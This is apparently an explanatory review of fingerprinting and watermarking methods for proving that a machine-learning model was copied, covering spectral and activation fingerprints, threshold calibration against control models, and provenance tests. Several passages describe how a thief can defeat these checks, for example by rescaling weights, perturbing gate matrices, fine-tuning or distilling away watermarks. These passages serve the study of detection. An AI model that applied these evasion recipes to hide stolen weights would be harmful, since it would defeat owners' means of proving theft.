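REEF is the best-known fingerprint based on CKA. According to Tang and colleagues, it compares two models' layer 18 activations at the last token of 200 questions, usually from TruthfulQA, and treats a score of at least 0.5 as a sign of common origin. They tested it on seven model families, each with a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, with an average of 0.718, compared with 0.843 for related pairs.

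Correcting the bias reduced these averages only to 0.646 and 0.801, and the two groups still overlapped. One base model, Qwen3 1.7B, was more similar to the unrelated Qwen2.5 7B than to its own instruction-tuned version. So the main problem is that separately trained language models do develop similar activations. The average corrected score between the seven trained base models was 0.69, and it fell to 0.46 when Tang and colleagues gave them new random weights.

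REEF's scores also depend heavily on the questions. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models and got scores of 0.19 to 0.24 on TruthfulQA, but 0.59 to 0.68 on sentences from film reviews. Tang and colleagues got far higher TruthfulQA scores with the same layer and number of questions, though the two studies used mostly different models, which may explain some of the gap. An examiner can't reuse a threshold of 0.5 with different models or questions without testing controls. A dishonest accuser could also pick the questions that give the highest score.

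### Spectral fingerprints

Spectral fingerprints summarise each weight matrix by its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Reordering or rotating the matrix's rows or columns changes these directions but not the singular values. The method uses no test inputs, so nobody can manipulate the result by choosing them.

SELF uses the query and key matrices. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) proposes Trace, a measure that uses all the main matrices of a transformer. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only the gate matrices.

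| Fingerprint | What it keeps from each model | Changes that don't affect it | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF, a distance | 256 singular values and 256 eigenvalues from each of 8 layers | Reordering, and invertible maps in attention | At most 23.3 | At least 34.5 |
| Trace, a similarity | The size of every main matrix in every layer | Reordering and rotation | Highest scores | Lower, but higher for models from one series |
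| Gate spectrum, a similarity | 8 numbers | Reordering, rotation and uniform rescaling of the gate matrices | At least 0.91 | At most 0.23 |

SELF multiplies the query and key matrices together so that a thief's changes cancel out. If the thief reorders the model's internal dimensions with a permutation matrix $P$ and applies an invertible map $C$ inside the attention layer, then

$$(PW_QC)(PW_KC^{-\top})^\top=P\,W_QW_K^\top P^\top,$$

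which has the same singular values as $W_QW_K^\top$. Multiplying the matrices the other way round, as $W_Q^\top W_K$, gives a smaller matrix whose eigenvalues (its scaling factors along directions that it doesn't turn) also survive both changes. SELF scales each list of values to length 1 and adds up the absolute differences between the two models' lists. When Zhang and colleagues reordered a small language model called OPT-1.3B, the summed differences between the query matrices were 2.7 million, but the SELF distance was 0.005.

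SELF's gap between 23.3 and 34.5 depends on which layers and matrices it compares. Using the last eight layers instead of the first eight, or the attention layer's other two matrices, would make some related models more distant than some unrelated ones. The most distant related model was a heavily pruned descendant of Llama 2. On LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models, SELF had an accuracy of 99.6 per cent with a threshold of 24. Zhang and colleagues chose that threshold partly because it gave the highest accuracy on LeafBench, so accuracy on new models may be lower. The main miss was a model made by merging in only a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

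Trace is a simpler method that compares the sizes of weight matrices. A matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights or, equivalently, of its squared singular values. For each type of matrix, Chen and colleagues list the sizes from the first layer to the last, stretch the shorter list if the models differ in depth, and calculate the correlation between the two lists. They then average the correlations across matrix types. They wanted to distinguish three groups: independent models, models of different sizes from one series (such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B), and models that share a base. Trace ranked the groups in that order, from least to most similar, while older weight fingerprints largely failed to separate the first two.

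This sensitivity is both a strength and a drawback when judging an accusation of theft. Models of different sizes in a series can resemble each other without sharing any weights, because their makers used the same training methods. A developer who independently followed a published recipe might also produce a model with a similar resemblance to the original. A fairly high Trace score is therefore weaker evidence of copied weights than a low p-value in Zhu and colleagues' test.

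The gate fingerprint measures how many directions each gate matrix effectively uses. He and colleagues take the 128 largest singular values, divide them by their total to get shares $s_i$, and compute

$$f=\exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give $f=4$, while four with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. The method divides the model's layers into eight groups from first to last and averages $f$ within each. It then compares two models by applying CKA to their lists of eight averages, which here equals the squared correlation between the lists.

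The margin in the table comes from 29 pairs. He et al. then tested 120 pairs, keeping 64 singular values per matrix instead of 128. At a threshold of 0.9, the fingerprint matched 27 of 30 related pairs, but also 4 of 90 unrelated ones. Eight numbers are probably too few to rule out coincidence, especially since $f$ may rise or fall smoothly through the layers in many models. Squaring the correlation also makes exactly opposite patterns count as identical, although this caused no false match in the 120 pairs.

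A thief can also attack the gate fingerprint directly. When He and colleagues changed the gate matrices along their strongest directions by at most 3 per cent of their size, the similarity between a model and its descendant fell to 0.89, below the 0.9 threshold. The altered model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 3 per cent. Random changes of similar size had almost no effect on the fingerprint.

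A thief can also alter all three spectral fingerprints by rescaling the model's weights. Language models usually normalise their activations before each attention or feed-forward part, then multiply them by learned scales. If a thief doubles one of these scales and halves the corresponding weights in the next matrices, the outputs stay the same but the singular values change. The examiner can undo this by multiplying the scales into the matrices before computing any fingerprint. A thief could still alter Trace by doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix in some layers but not others. This would not alter SELF, because it uses the product of the two matrices.

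### Trajectories through the layers

TrFP, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, measures how activations change from layer to layer. Let $h_l$ be a model's activations for the last token of an input after layer $l$, with $h_0$ as the starting point. TrFP records three numbers for each layer and input:

$$\rho_l=\frac{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}{\|h_l\|},\qquad \delta_l=\rho_l-\rho_{l-1},\qquad e_l=\|h_{l+1}-h_0\|.$$

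The three measurements for each layer are the relative size of its change, how much that size differs from the previous layer's, and the total distance travelled so far. All three depend only on lengths, so reordering or rotating the activations doesn't change them. TrFP subtracts each layer's average over the inputs, because unrelated models may share the general pattern these averages capture, and compares what remains by cosine similarity.

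Tang and colleagues compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from seven families, using a threshold of 0.5 for every method:

| Fingerprint | Average, related | Average, unrelated | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| AttnDiff, which compares attention patterns | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
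| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

The common threshold of 0.5 favours TrFP, which worked there without adjustment. AttnDiff's averages for related and unrelated pairs are far apart, and it might correctly reject many more unrelated pairs at a threshold of 0.9. The cosine of weights might recognise more related pairs at 0.2. TrFP was also very stable under further training, with a similarity of at least 0.999 for all six descendants of Llama 2 7B, including Llemma. Merged models scored lowest, at about 0.8.

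TrFP needs secret test inputs. When Tang and colleagues trained models to evade it on a known set of inputs, the similarity on that set fell almost to −1, but it stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private set. TrFP also needs about 100 to 200 inputs, since results with 10 or 20 were unstable.

TrFP, SELF and the gate fingerprint all recognised "distilled" models, but this does not mean that they detect distillation. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training an existing Qwen model on answers from R1, its own much larger model. Zhang and colleagues measured the distilled model's distance from that Qwen model (3.4), not from R1, so the fingerprint had recognised an ordinary case of further training.

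### Stolen image encoders

For some models, internal activations are the product that customers buy. An image encoder turns a picture into a representation, a list of perhaps 512 or 2,048 numbers, which customers use to train their own classifiers. A thief can query the encoder and train a new network to produce similar representations.

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) stole encoders this way and measured the Euclidean distance between the victim's and the surrogate's representations of the victim's training pictures. For comparison, they used a control encoder with the victim's architecture and training data but a different random seed. They trained each surrogate to minimise one of three losses. Mean squared error penalises any difference between the two encoders' representations. InfoNCE and soft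 nearest neighbours are lower when the surrogate places matching pictures closer together than non-matching ones.

| Victim's training data | Queries | Control | Mean squared error | InfoNCE | Soft nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 34.1 | 26.6 | 44.0 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 34.1 | 14.6 | 40.0 | 12.8 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 65.8 | 25.2 | 36.2 | 119.6 |

Surrogates trained with more queries were closer to the CIFAR-10 victim, whichever loss was used. But only the surrogates trained with mean squared error, which directly minimises the distance being measured, were always closer to the victim than the control, an encoder that had never learned from it. The InfoNCE surrogates of the CIFAR-10 victim and the soft-nearest-neighbours surrogate of the ImageNet victim were farther away than the control. Dziedzic and colleagues concluded that with these two losses,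 distance hardly distinguishes a stolen encoder from an unrelated one.

The more distant surrogates were not necessarily worse. With 9,000 queries, CIFAR-10 classifiers built on the surrogates trained with mean squared error and InfoNCE both reached 75.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.0 per cent for the victim. InfoNCE probably allows the surrogate's representations to differ from the victim's in overall scale or arrangement, as long as the right pictures are near each other.

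Dziedzic and colleagues compared the raw numbers in the representations position by position. An examiner could instead align the representations first or use CKA, and either method would still work if a thief had rotated the surrogate's output. But alignment would discard some evidence of copying. A surrogate trained to reproduce the victim's numbers learns to put each feature in the same position as the victim does, and nothing in an independent encoder's training leads it to do so.

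## Setting the threshold for calling a model a copy

An examiner can't interpret the distance between a victim and a suspect without knowing what distances innocent models show. Calibration against other models is therefore essential in a dispute over theft, and the choice of these control models determines the threshold and can reverse the verdict. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot and colleagues treat this calibration as an optional part of the decision.

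### Which innocent models to compare

Suppose an examiner collects four groups of control models and records how close the closest model in each group comes to the victim:

| Control models | What they share with the victim | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, new random seed | Data, architecture and training recipe | 0.42 |
| Other data | Architecture and recipe | 0.50 |
| Other architecture | Data | 0.58 |
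| Another developer's model | Only the task | 0.70 |

If the examiner sets the threshold just below the closest control, it could fall between 0.42 and 0.70, depending on the group of controls. A suspect at a distance of 0.55 would count as a copy with either of the last two groups, but not with either of the first two.

The threshold should be based on the model closest to the victim that an honest developer could plausibly have built. If the victim's training data is public, a rival may have trained the same architecture on it with a published recipe, and the first group represents that rival. If the data is private, an honest rival could not have used it but may have collected very similar data. A stricter threshold misses more copies, especially surrogates.

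*Holmes* (2025), a paper on verifying who owns a vision model, shows the risk of ignoring similarity between training sets. It examines dataset inference, which looks for signs that a suspect model learned from the victim's data. The method wrongly identified one network as stolen from another in all three comparisons between networks fine-tuned on different datasets. *Holmes* also cites earlier findings that the method easily makes mistakes when the two training sets have similar distributions.

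The hardest case depends on the measure. DeepJudge's robustness distance hardly distinguished models trained from new seeds from those trained on new data, whereas Zest distances were small between models in the same architecture family. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that fingerprints derived from the starting weights can separate two language models with different seeds, even if they train on identical data in the same order.

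A language model can match one trained separately by another company as often as it matches one from its own developer. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave small pre-trained models 1,000 unfinished sentences and counted how often two models chose the same next token. The average pair matched 33 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-2 Large matched GPT-2 Medium 64 per cent of the time, and it matched Megatron-GPT2, which NVIDIA trained separately to the same general design, equally often. A threshold of 50 per cent, chosen from the average alone, would therefore wrongly identify Megatron-GPT2 as a copy.

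The opposite mistake appears in another of the closest pairs, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Sailor 0.5B, which matched 61 per cent of the time. Sailor's developers built it by training Qwen1.5 further, but the benchmark lists both as separately pre-trained. If an examiner unknowingly uses such a descendant as a control, the baseline for unrelated models becomes too high and real copies pass as independent.

### What a few controls can prove

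Suppose a test misclassifies none of $n$ control models. If its true false positive rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Controls, none misclassified | The false positive rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

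DeepJudge had 24 controls for CIFAR-10 and IPGuard had 80. If a test wrongly calls even one of 24 controls a copy, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate rises to 18.3 per cent. The control set in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) has ten image classifiers, all trained with the victim's optimiser and settings but different seeds. Each has a different architecture, so the set can't show how much models of the same architecture vary.

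An examiner can get a much lower estimate of the false-accusation rate by assuming that innocent distances follow a bell curve. DeepJudge's threshold for robustness distance on CIFAR-10 is 3.7 standard deviations below the average of its controls trained on other data. On a bell curve, only about 0.01 per cent of innocent models would fall below it. But 24 models are too few to show whether distances still follow a bell curve that far from the average, and a false accusation is most likely to come from an unusual innocent model.

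A simpler rule sets the threshold at the closest control's distance from the victim. If the suspect is not a copy and comes from the same population as the 24 controls, each of the 25 models is equally likely to be the closest to the victim. The chance of wrongly calling the suspect a copy is then 1 in 25, or 4 per cent.

These calculations assume that the controls are independent. *LiteGuard* (2026), a fingerprinting method, adds checkpoints from the training of each control model to its control set. This provides more varied material for designing fingerprints, but checkpoints from the same training run are related, so ten of them don't count as ten independently developed models.

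More queries can't replace more controls either. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that puts $M$ secret questions to a suspect and counts the planted answers it gives. If an unmarked model gives each planted answer 10 per cent of the time, independently, then with $M = 10$ it will give five or more only 0.16 per cent of the time. That figure accounts for chance within one model, but not for the possibility that some innocent model gives the planted answers much more often. The paper checked for this on 14 unmarked public models from different lineages, but even no errors among 14 would be consistent with a false positive rate of 19 per cent.

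### Searching for copies among many models

Even an accurate test produces many false accusations when copies are rare. Suppose a sharing site has 1,000 models, of which 10 are copies of the victim. A test that detects 95 per cent of copies and has a 1 per cent false positive rate will flag, on average,

$$10\times0.95=9.5\ \text{copies}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 990\times0.01=9.9\ \text{innocent models}.$$

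A flagged model is therefore slightly less likely to be a copy than not. If the false positive rate is 11.7 per cent, which 24 clean controls can't rule out, the test will flag about 116 models that aren't copies, and only 8 per cent of the flagged models will be copies.

Researchers usually test on a more balanced mix. With 100 copies and 100 innocent models, the same test would flag 95 copies and one innocent model, so 99 per cent of the flagged models would be copies. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) used a balanced set of simulations for convenience and notes that real cases may not be balanced. An owner who has other grounds for suspecting a particular company is more likely to be right when calling a model a copy than one who searches a whole site, even if both measure the same distance.

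### Testing whether a suspect is closer to a marked or an unmarked model

A fixed threshold for trigger set accuracy fails if innocent models also give many of the planted answers. *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack* (Luan, Tan and colleagues, NDSS 2026) gives the example of an ambiguous picture that a model rates 51 per cent car and 49 per cent truck. If the owner plants "truck" as the answer, an innocent model trained slightly differently may give it too.

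They therefore compare the suspect with a benign model, which the owner trains without the watermark, as well as with the watermarked one. The examiner submits the trigger inputs to all three models and runs two chi-square tests. Each test counts how often every combination of two models' answers occurs, and compares the counts with those expected if the answers were unrelated. The test on the suspect and the watermarked model gives a p-value $p_w$, and the test on the suspect and the benign model gives $p_b$. A small p-value indicates a strong association. The examiner then computes

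$$r=\frac{p_w}{p_b}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the suspect's answers are more strongly associated with the watermarked model's, and a ratio above 1 means they are closer to the benign model's. Luan and colleagues applied the test to surrogates they had extracted from watermarked CIFAR-10 models. "Retraining" below means ordinary training on the victim's answers. SSLExtraction, their own attack, first learns general image features without labels and then chooses widely spaced queries.

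| Watermark | Attack | Surrogate's trigger accuracy | Benign models' trigger accuracy | $p_w$ | $p_b$ | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based | Retraining | 57.6% | 0.6% | $10^{-30}$ | $10^{-8}$ | Watermarked |
| Margin-based | SSLExtraction | 5.4% | 0.6% | $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-86}$ | Benign |
| MAT | Retraining | 56.3% | 45.4% | $10^{-34}$ | $10^{-74}$ | Benign |
| MAT | SSLExtraction | 44.5% | 45.4% | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-115}$ | Benign |

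The last row shows the advantage of a relative test. The MAT watermark distinguishes marked from unmarked models poorly, since benign models give the planted answers as often as the suspect does. Without that comparison, a $p_w$ of $10^{-18}$ would look like overwhelming evidence of copying.

Every suspect in the table was a surrogate of the watermarked model, but all six surrogates of the MAT victim came out closer to the benign model, including one that gave 64.5 per cent of the planted answers. By the published p-values, so did 13 of the 24 surrogates across four watermarks. (For two of the 13, the published ratio has the wrong sign in its exponent.) A high ratio is evidence that the suspect lacks the watermark, but it doesn't rule out copying.

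The choice of benign model can make this worse. For watermarks that the owner adds by fine-tuning, Luan and colleagues suggest using the checkpoint from just before the mark was added, which is the owner's own model. A surrogate that copies everything except the mark should closely resemble that checkpoint, and the test will then classify a successful theft as benign.

The ratio also doesn't come with an error rate. Deciding at $r=1$ still uses a threshold, although Luan and colleagues present the ratio as an alternative to manually chosen ones. They report the ratio on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for surrogates but not for independent models, so their results don't show how often an independent model would fall below 1. An examiner can estimate that rate by computing $r$ for a set of control models.

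### Provenance testing for language models

Nikolić and colleagues use control models to test whether a language model $g$ derives from a suspected parent $f$ by fine-tuning or similar changes. The test requires only query access. The examiner submits $T$ unfinished sentences, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and computes $\mu$, the share on which $f$ and $g$ choose the same token. For each control model $c_i$, the examiner then computes $\mu_i$, the share on which $c_i$ and $g$ choose the same token, and uses a z-test to check whether $\mu$ is significantly higher than $\mu_i$.

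Suppose that the suspected parent matches $g$ on 50 per cent of 1,000 prompts and the closest control matches it on 40 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap is 4.5 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. The verdict is "derived" only if the suspected parent beats every control by more than chance would explain.

Nikolić and colleagues set the overall significance level at 5 per cent. This limits the chance that random sampling of prompts makes $f$ look closer to $g$ than every control when it isn't. The examiner can treat the 5 per cent as a limit on the chance of falsely accusing an independent developer only by also assuming that derived models stay similar to their parents and that the controls show how similar an unrelated model can be. Nikolić and colleagues state that they can't derive error bounds for these assumptions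 and can only check them by experiment.

The evaluation used two collections of models from Hugging Face. Bench-A has 100 models derived from 10 pre-trained ones. Bench-B has 57 pre-trained models, 383 derived from them and 148 others. The test had to pick the parent from all the pre-trained models, with the rest serving as controls. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct (precision), and it identified 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models (recall).

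With only four random controls, precision fell to 55 per cent on Bench-A and below 10 per cent on Bench-B, which includes specialised models for subjects such as medicine and programming. Programming models naturally resemble each other, and when the controls are general-purpose models, that resemblance can be mistaken for copying. Nikolić and colleagues recommend choosing controls that match the suspected parent's language and purpose.

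More prompts also reduced precision:

| Prompts | Precision, Bench-B | Recall, Bench-B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 77% |

With more prompts, the test detects smaller differences in similarity, some of which have causes other than derivation. A tiny p-value then shows that a resemblance is real, but not that one model was derived from the other.

When the examiner named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100 per cent. But each false pair matched a derived model with a randomly chosen non-parent, which is easy to rule out. A better test would pair each derived model with the unrelated model most similar to its parent.

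### LLMPrint and its 13 control models

Random prompts waste many queries on answers that most models share. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, which applies the idea of boundary inputs to language models. The owner picks 300 pairs of related words, such as "cat" and "dog". For each pair, the owner starts with an instruction to output a random word and searches for a string of extra tokens that makes the victim slightly favour one of the two words. The victim's 300 preferences form its fingerprint, and the examiner measures the share $A$ that the suspect reproduces. If the service returns only text, the examiner submits each prompt 100 times and counts the words, which takes 30,000 queries.

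The threshold comes from unrelated models. If their average agreement with the victim is $\mu$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, LLMPrint calls a suspect derived when

$$A\ge\mu+1.64\,\sigma.$$

If innocent scores follow a bell curve, 5 per cent of innocent models will exceed this threshold.

Hu and colleagues evaluated the method on about 700 suspect models, but they set the threshold with only 13 others, drawn from seven families and including three Qwen models and two from the GPT-2 family. Such a small sample leaves $\mu$ and $\sigma$ uncertain. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the expected false positive rate to about 7 per cent, even if the bell curve fits and all 13 models are independent.

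In tests on five victim models, LLMPrint wrongly flagged a much lower share of unrelated suspects as copies, at most 1.5 per cent. With access to token probabilities, it detected 90 to 97 per cent of models made by further training and 88 to 96 per cent of quantized ones, which store the weights less precisely. With only the output text, detection rates ranged from 81 to 98 per cent. It also identified 64 of 70 models that people had made by merging Llama 3 8B with others.

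The innocent suspects are less reassuring than their number suggests because they come from only a few families. For Llama 3 8B, there were 373 unrelated models made by further training, but all of them descend from the other four victims. If none of those four resembles Llama 3, their descendants probably won't either. The test set shows that LLMPrint works on these families, but it provides little evidence about how the method would do on another family.

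The threshold also depends on the number of queries. When Hu and colleagues submitted each prompt 200 times instead of 100, the false positive rate for Llama 3 rose to 9.3 per cent. An examiner who changes the settings should therefore remeasure the controls.

### A set of possible sources

A model may have several ancestors. Someone may have fine-tuned it from a model that was itself a fine-tuned version of another. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, propose a method that returns a set of possible sources from a pool of candidates:

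1. Submit the same prompts to the suspect and every candidate, and record each candidate's distance from the suspect on each prompt. This can be 0 if the next tokens match and 1 if they don't.
2. Find the candidate whose average distance is farthest below the pool's average, relative to its variability.
3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates within each prompt and repeat step 2. Do this 1,000 times to see how low the result falls when no candidate is special.
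4. If at most 5 per cent of the shuffles give a result as low as the real one, move that candidate into the set and start again with the rest. Otherwise stop.

Qiu and colleagues prove a coverage guarantee. If $\mathcal M^*$ is the set of true sources, $\hat{\mathcal M}$ the set that the method returns, $N$ the number of prompts and $\alpha$ the chosen error level, then

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\Pr\big(\mathcal M^*\subseteq\hat{\mathcal M}\big)\ge1-\alpha.$$

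With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, the set contains all the true sources with probability at least 95 per cent as the number of prompts grows without limit. The theorem doesn't establish how many prompts are enough. It requires the prompts to be drawn independently and the differences between candidates' distances to vary, so it doesn't apply if two candidates give identical answers.

The most important condition is the proof's definition of the true sources as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. The theorem therefore assumes the link between closeness and descent that an accuser has to prove. If an unrelated model is closer to the suspect than the suspect's real parent is, the guarantee applies to the unrelated model. It also excludes a grandparent when the parent is closer. The proof requires more distant models in the pool as well, because the method can't single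 out any source if all the candidates are equally close.

The guarantee doesn't prevent the method from naming unrelated candidates, since a method that always named every candidate would satisfy it. By a second theorem, the method recovers exactly the true sources with high probability, but only if every true source is closer than every unrelated candidate by a fixed margin. Without that margin, the set may include an unrelated model from the parent's family.

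But the sets were small in experiments with 455 models. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the method found both in 96 per cent of cases and returned 2.1 models on average.

Qiu and colleagues also propose using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score", where a high value supports a developer who denies copying. The score averaged more than 0.85 when no candidate was a source, and almost 0 when one was. But a high score only means that no candidate stood out, so a model whose real source is missing from the pool would also score well, and a model tested with too few prompts might too. The score also isn't a probability of innocence, since an exact p-value would average about 0.5 when no candidate is special.

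### Several metrics and many suspects

How well DeepJudge's voting protects against the errors of any one metric depends on whether the metrics err on the same models. Suppose three metrics each have a false positive rate of 5 per cent and the majority decides the verdict. The majority will wrongly flag a model that isn't a copy only 0.7 per cent of the time if the metrics' errors are independent, but 5 per cent of the time, the same as a single metric, if they always err on the same models.

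Metrics computed on the same two models usually err together. DeepJudge's two black-box metrics, for example, use the same altered pictures, so an innocent model that shares the victim's errors on them will score low on both. To find the error rate of the vote, the examiner should run the complete procedure on the controls and count how often it calls one a copy. Multiplying the separate error rates is valid only if there is reason to believe the errors are independent, as there was for the transformer blocks in Zhu and colleagues' test.

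The count should use controls that played no part in designing the test. *IrisFP* (2026) ranks its fingerprints by how well they separate pirated from independent models, then uses the same two groups to set a threshold for each fingerprint. This makes good use of the available models, but the error rate will be lower on those models than on new ones.

Running several tests raises the risk of a false accusation if one positive result is enough to accuse. If an examiner tries six metrics with 5 per cent false positive rates and reports whichever one flags the suspect, that risk can reach 30 per cent. Testing one innocent model separately against 50 candidate parents at the 5 per cent level gives at least one false match 92 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent. Qiu and colleagues found that four earlier methods returned more false sources as the pool of candidates grew.

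The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so with six metrics and an overall level of 5 per cent, each metric is tested at 0.83 per cent. It is valid however strongly the tests depend on one another. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Nikolić and colleagues use, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on. A correction is necessary when any one positive result can lead to an accusation, but their test would control false positives without one, because a single failed comparison with a control clears the suspect.

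Keeping the chance of even one false accusation to 5 per cent in a search of 1,000 models requires a false positive rate of 0.005 per cent for each model. Showing that rate by counting errors on controls would take about 60,000 independent models, with none misclassified. Permutation tests on weights can give valid p-values that small without such a collection, but only if the examiner can read the suspect's weights.

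## Testing whether a watermark or fingerprint has been removed

An examiner who finds no mark in a suspect model still has to work out whether someone removed it. Under Adi and colleagues' definition, a mark has been removed if the detection test fails and the model is still useful. The model must still be useful because otherwise setting all the weights to zero would count as removal. Neither condition depends on how far the weights moved, but that distance can show that the suspect came from the marked model.

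### A failed test on a useful model

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (*SoK*, 2021) tested 11 watermarks for image classifiers against a large set of removal attacks. An attack succeeded if it brought the watermark's score below the decision threshold and reduced the model's test accuracy by at most five percentage points. They call this drop in accuracy the stealing loss.

They set each threshold by scoring unmarked models, 30 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, with 100 random keys. They fitted a bell curve to the scores and picked the value that an unmarked model would exceed 5 per cent of the time. These are five of the results:

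| Watermark | What the owner plants | Threshold, CIFAR-10 | Threshold, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | One label for pictures with an added pattern | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Adi | Random labels for abstract pictures | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Frontier Stitching | The right labels for adversarial pictures | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| Uchida | Bits in the weights | 58.0% | 58.2% |
| Blackmarks | Bits coded in two groups of classes | 62.3% | 80.7% |

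An examiner therefore can't compare raw scores between watermarks. A CIFAR-10 model that scores 60 per cent has lost its Blackmarks watermark, while one that scores 16 per cent still carries an Adi watermark. To put all the marks on one scale, Lukas and colleagues convert a raw score $x$, with threshold $\theta$, to a value that simplifies to

$$S=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{1-x}{2(1-\theta)}\Big).$$

This is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 at the threshold. The two models come out at 0.47 and 0.51.

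In Frontier Stitching, the owner marks a model by training it to label misleading pictures correctly. Adversarial training, which an innocent developer might use, teaches a model much the same thing. If none of the control models had such training, the threshold will be too low and the test may detect a watermark in a model that has none.

None of the 11 watermarks survived every attack. The best attack on each watermark lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by at most three on ImageNet. The most effective attack was transfer learning, in which the attacker takes a model already trained for another task and trains it further on the victim's answers. It removed all 11 watermarks on both datasets when combined with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less confident. Lukas and colleagues write that transfer learning alone removed all 11 on CIFAR-10,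 but in their detailed results one watermark, DAWN, survived it. DAWN deliberately returns wrong labels for a small share of queries. They defeated it by querying the victim with several variations of each picture and averaging the answers.

The attacks were cheap but depended on suitable data. Training an ImageNet network from scratch took about 100 hours and cost $43, while transfer learning cost about $10. The attacker needed at least 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for transfer learning and 20,000 for ordinary retraining. When the attacker queried with pictures from another collection, almost all the CIFAR-10 marks survived, and the ImageNet surrogate was too inaccurate to count as a successful attack.

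Reordering the hidden units removed DeepSigns, a watermark stored in a layer's activations, without changing the model's outputs. The removal counts as successful by the standard, but an examiner with both the original and altered weights could restore the order of the units and then read the watermark.

The other attack, weight shifting, exploits the way Uchida's watermark is read, from the average of a layer's filters. The attacker subtracts $\lambda$ times the average filter from every filter, which leaves an average of

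$$\overline W'=(1-\lambda)\,\overline W.$$

At $\lambda=1$, the average is zero and the message disappears. Above 1, the totals that encode the bits all change sign, so every bit flips. The attacker also adds a little noise, then fine-tunes the model to recover its accuracy. If the fine-tuned model still had every bit inverted, its score would be zero, far below the threshold. But an independent model is no more likely to match none of the 256 bits than all of them, so the owner should also check for an inverted message.

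### How the threshold changes the verdict

Whether a watermark counts as removed can depend on the trigger set accuracy required to establish ownership. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 55 marked models, covering 11 watermarking methods and five datasets. They excluded any attack that reduced test accuracy by more than 5 per cent. Fine-tuning removed 19 of the 55 watermarks when ownership required a trigger set accuracy of at least 10 per cent, and 36 when it required at least 80 per cent.

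A high threshold reduces false accusations but makes the watermark or fingerprint easier to remove. The examiner should set the threshold before testing the suspected copy.

The owner's own copy must also pass the test before the attack. Lee and colleagues examined several marks, including the entangled watermark, which ties a model's activations for trigger pictures to those for ordinary ones. In their CIFAR-10 model, fine-tuning reduced this watermark's trigger set accuracy from 15.5 per cent to 4.6 per cent, but even the original figure would have been weak evidence of ownership.

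Attackers were better at removing a watermark when they knew its type, even without the secret trigger pictures. Lee and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that redraws pictures, to produce substitutes that set off the planted answer. They then fine-tuned the stolen model to give these substitutes other labels, chosen at random. For a CIFAR-10 watermark that used trigger pictures from an unrelated collection, trigger set accuracy was 99.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 17.3 per cent after the informed attack.

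Failing a fingerprint test is normal for an independent model, so it counts as removal only if the suspect derives from the victim.

*IPRemover* (Zong, Chow and colleagues) removed fingerprints from CIFAR-10 classifiers without any real training images. The attack generates images from the stolen model, trains a new network on them from scratch, and then distils the stolen model into it. During distillation, the new network learns from a mixture of the stolen model's outputs and its own, which keeps it from resembling the stolen model too closely.

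One of the fingerprints they attacked was MetaFinger, a set of noisy inputs that only the victim and its copies should classify correctly. The threshold was 62 per cent:

| Real data available to the attacker | Test accuracy | Accuracy lost | Fingerprint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | 90.9% | – | 100% |
| None | 83.0% | 7.9 points | 44.3% |
| 1% | 84.6% | 6.3 points | 39.7% |
| 5% | 87.4% | 3.5 points | 33.0% |

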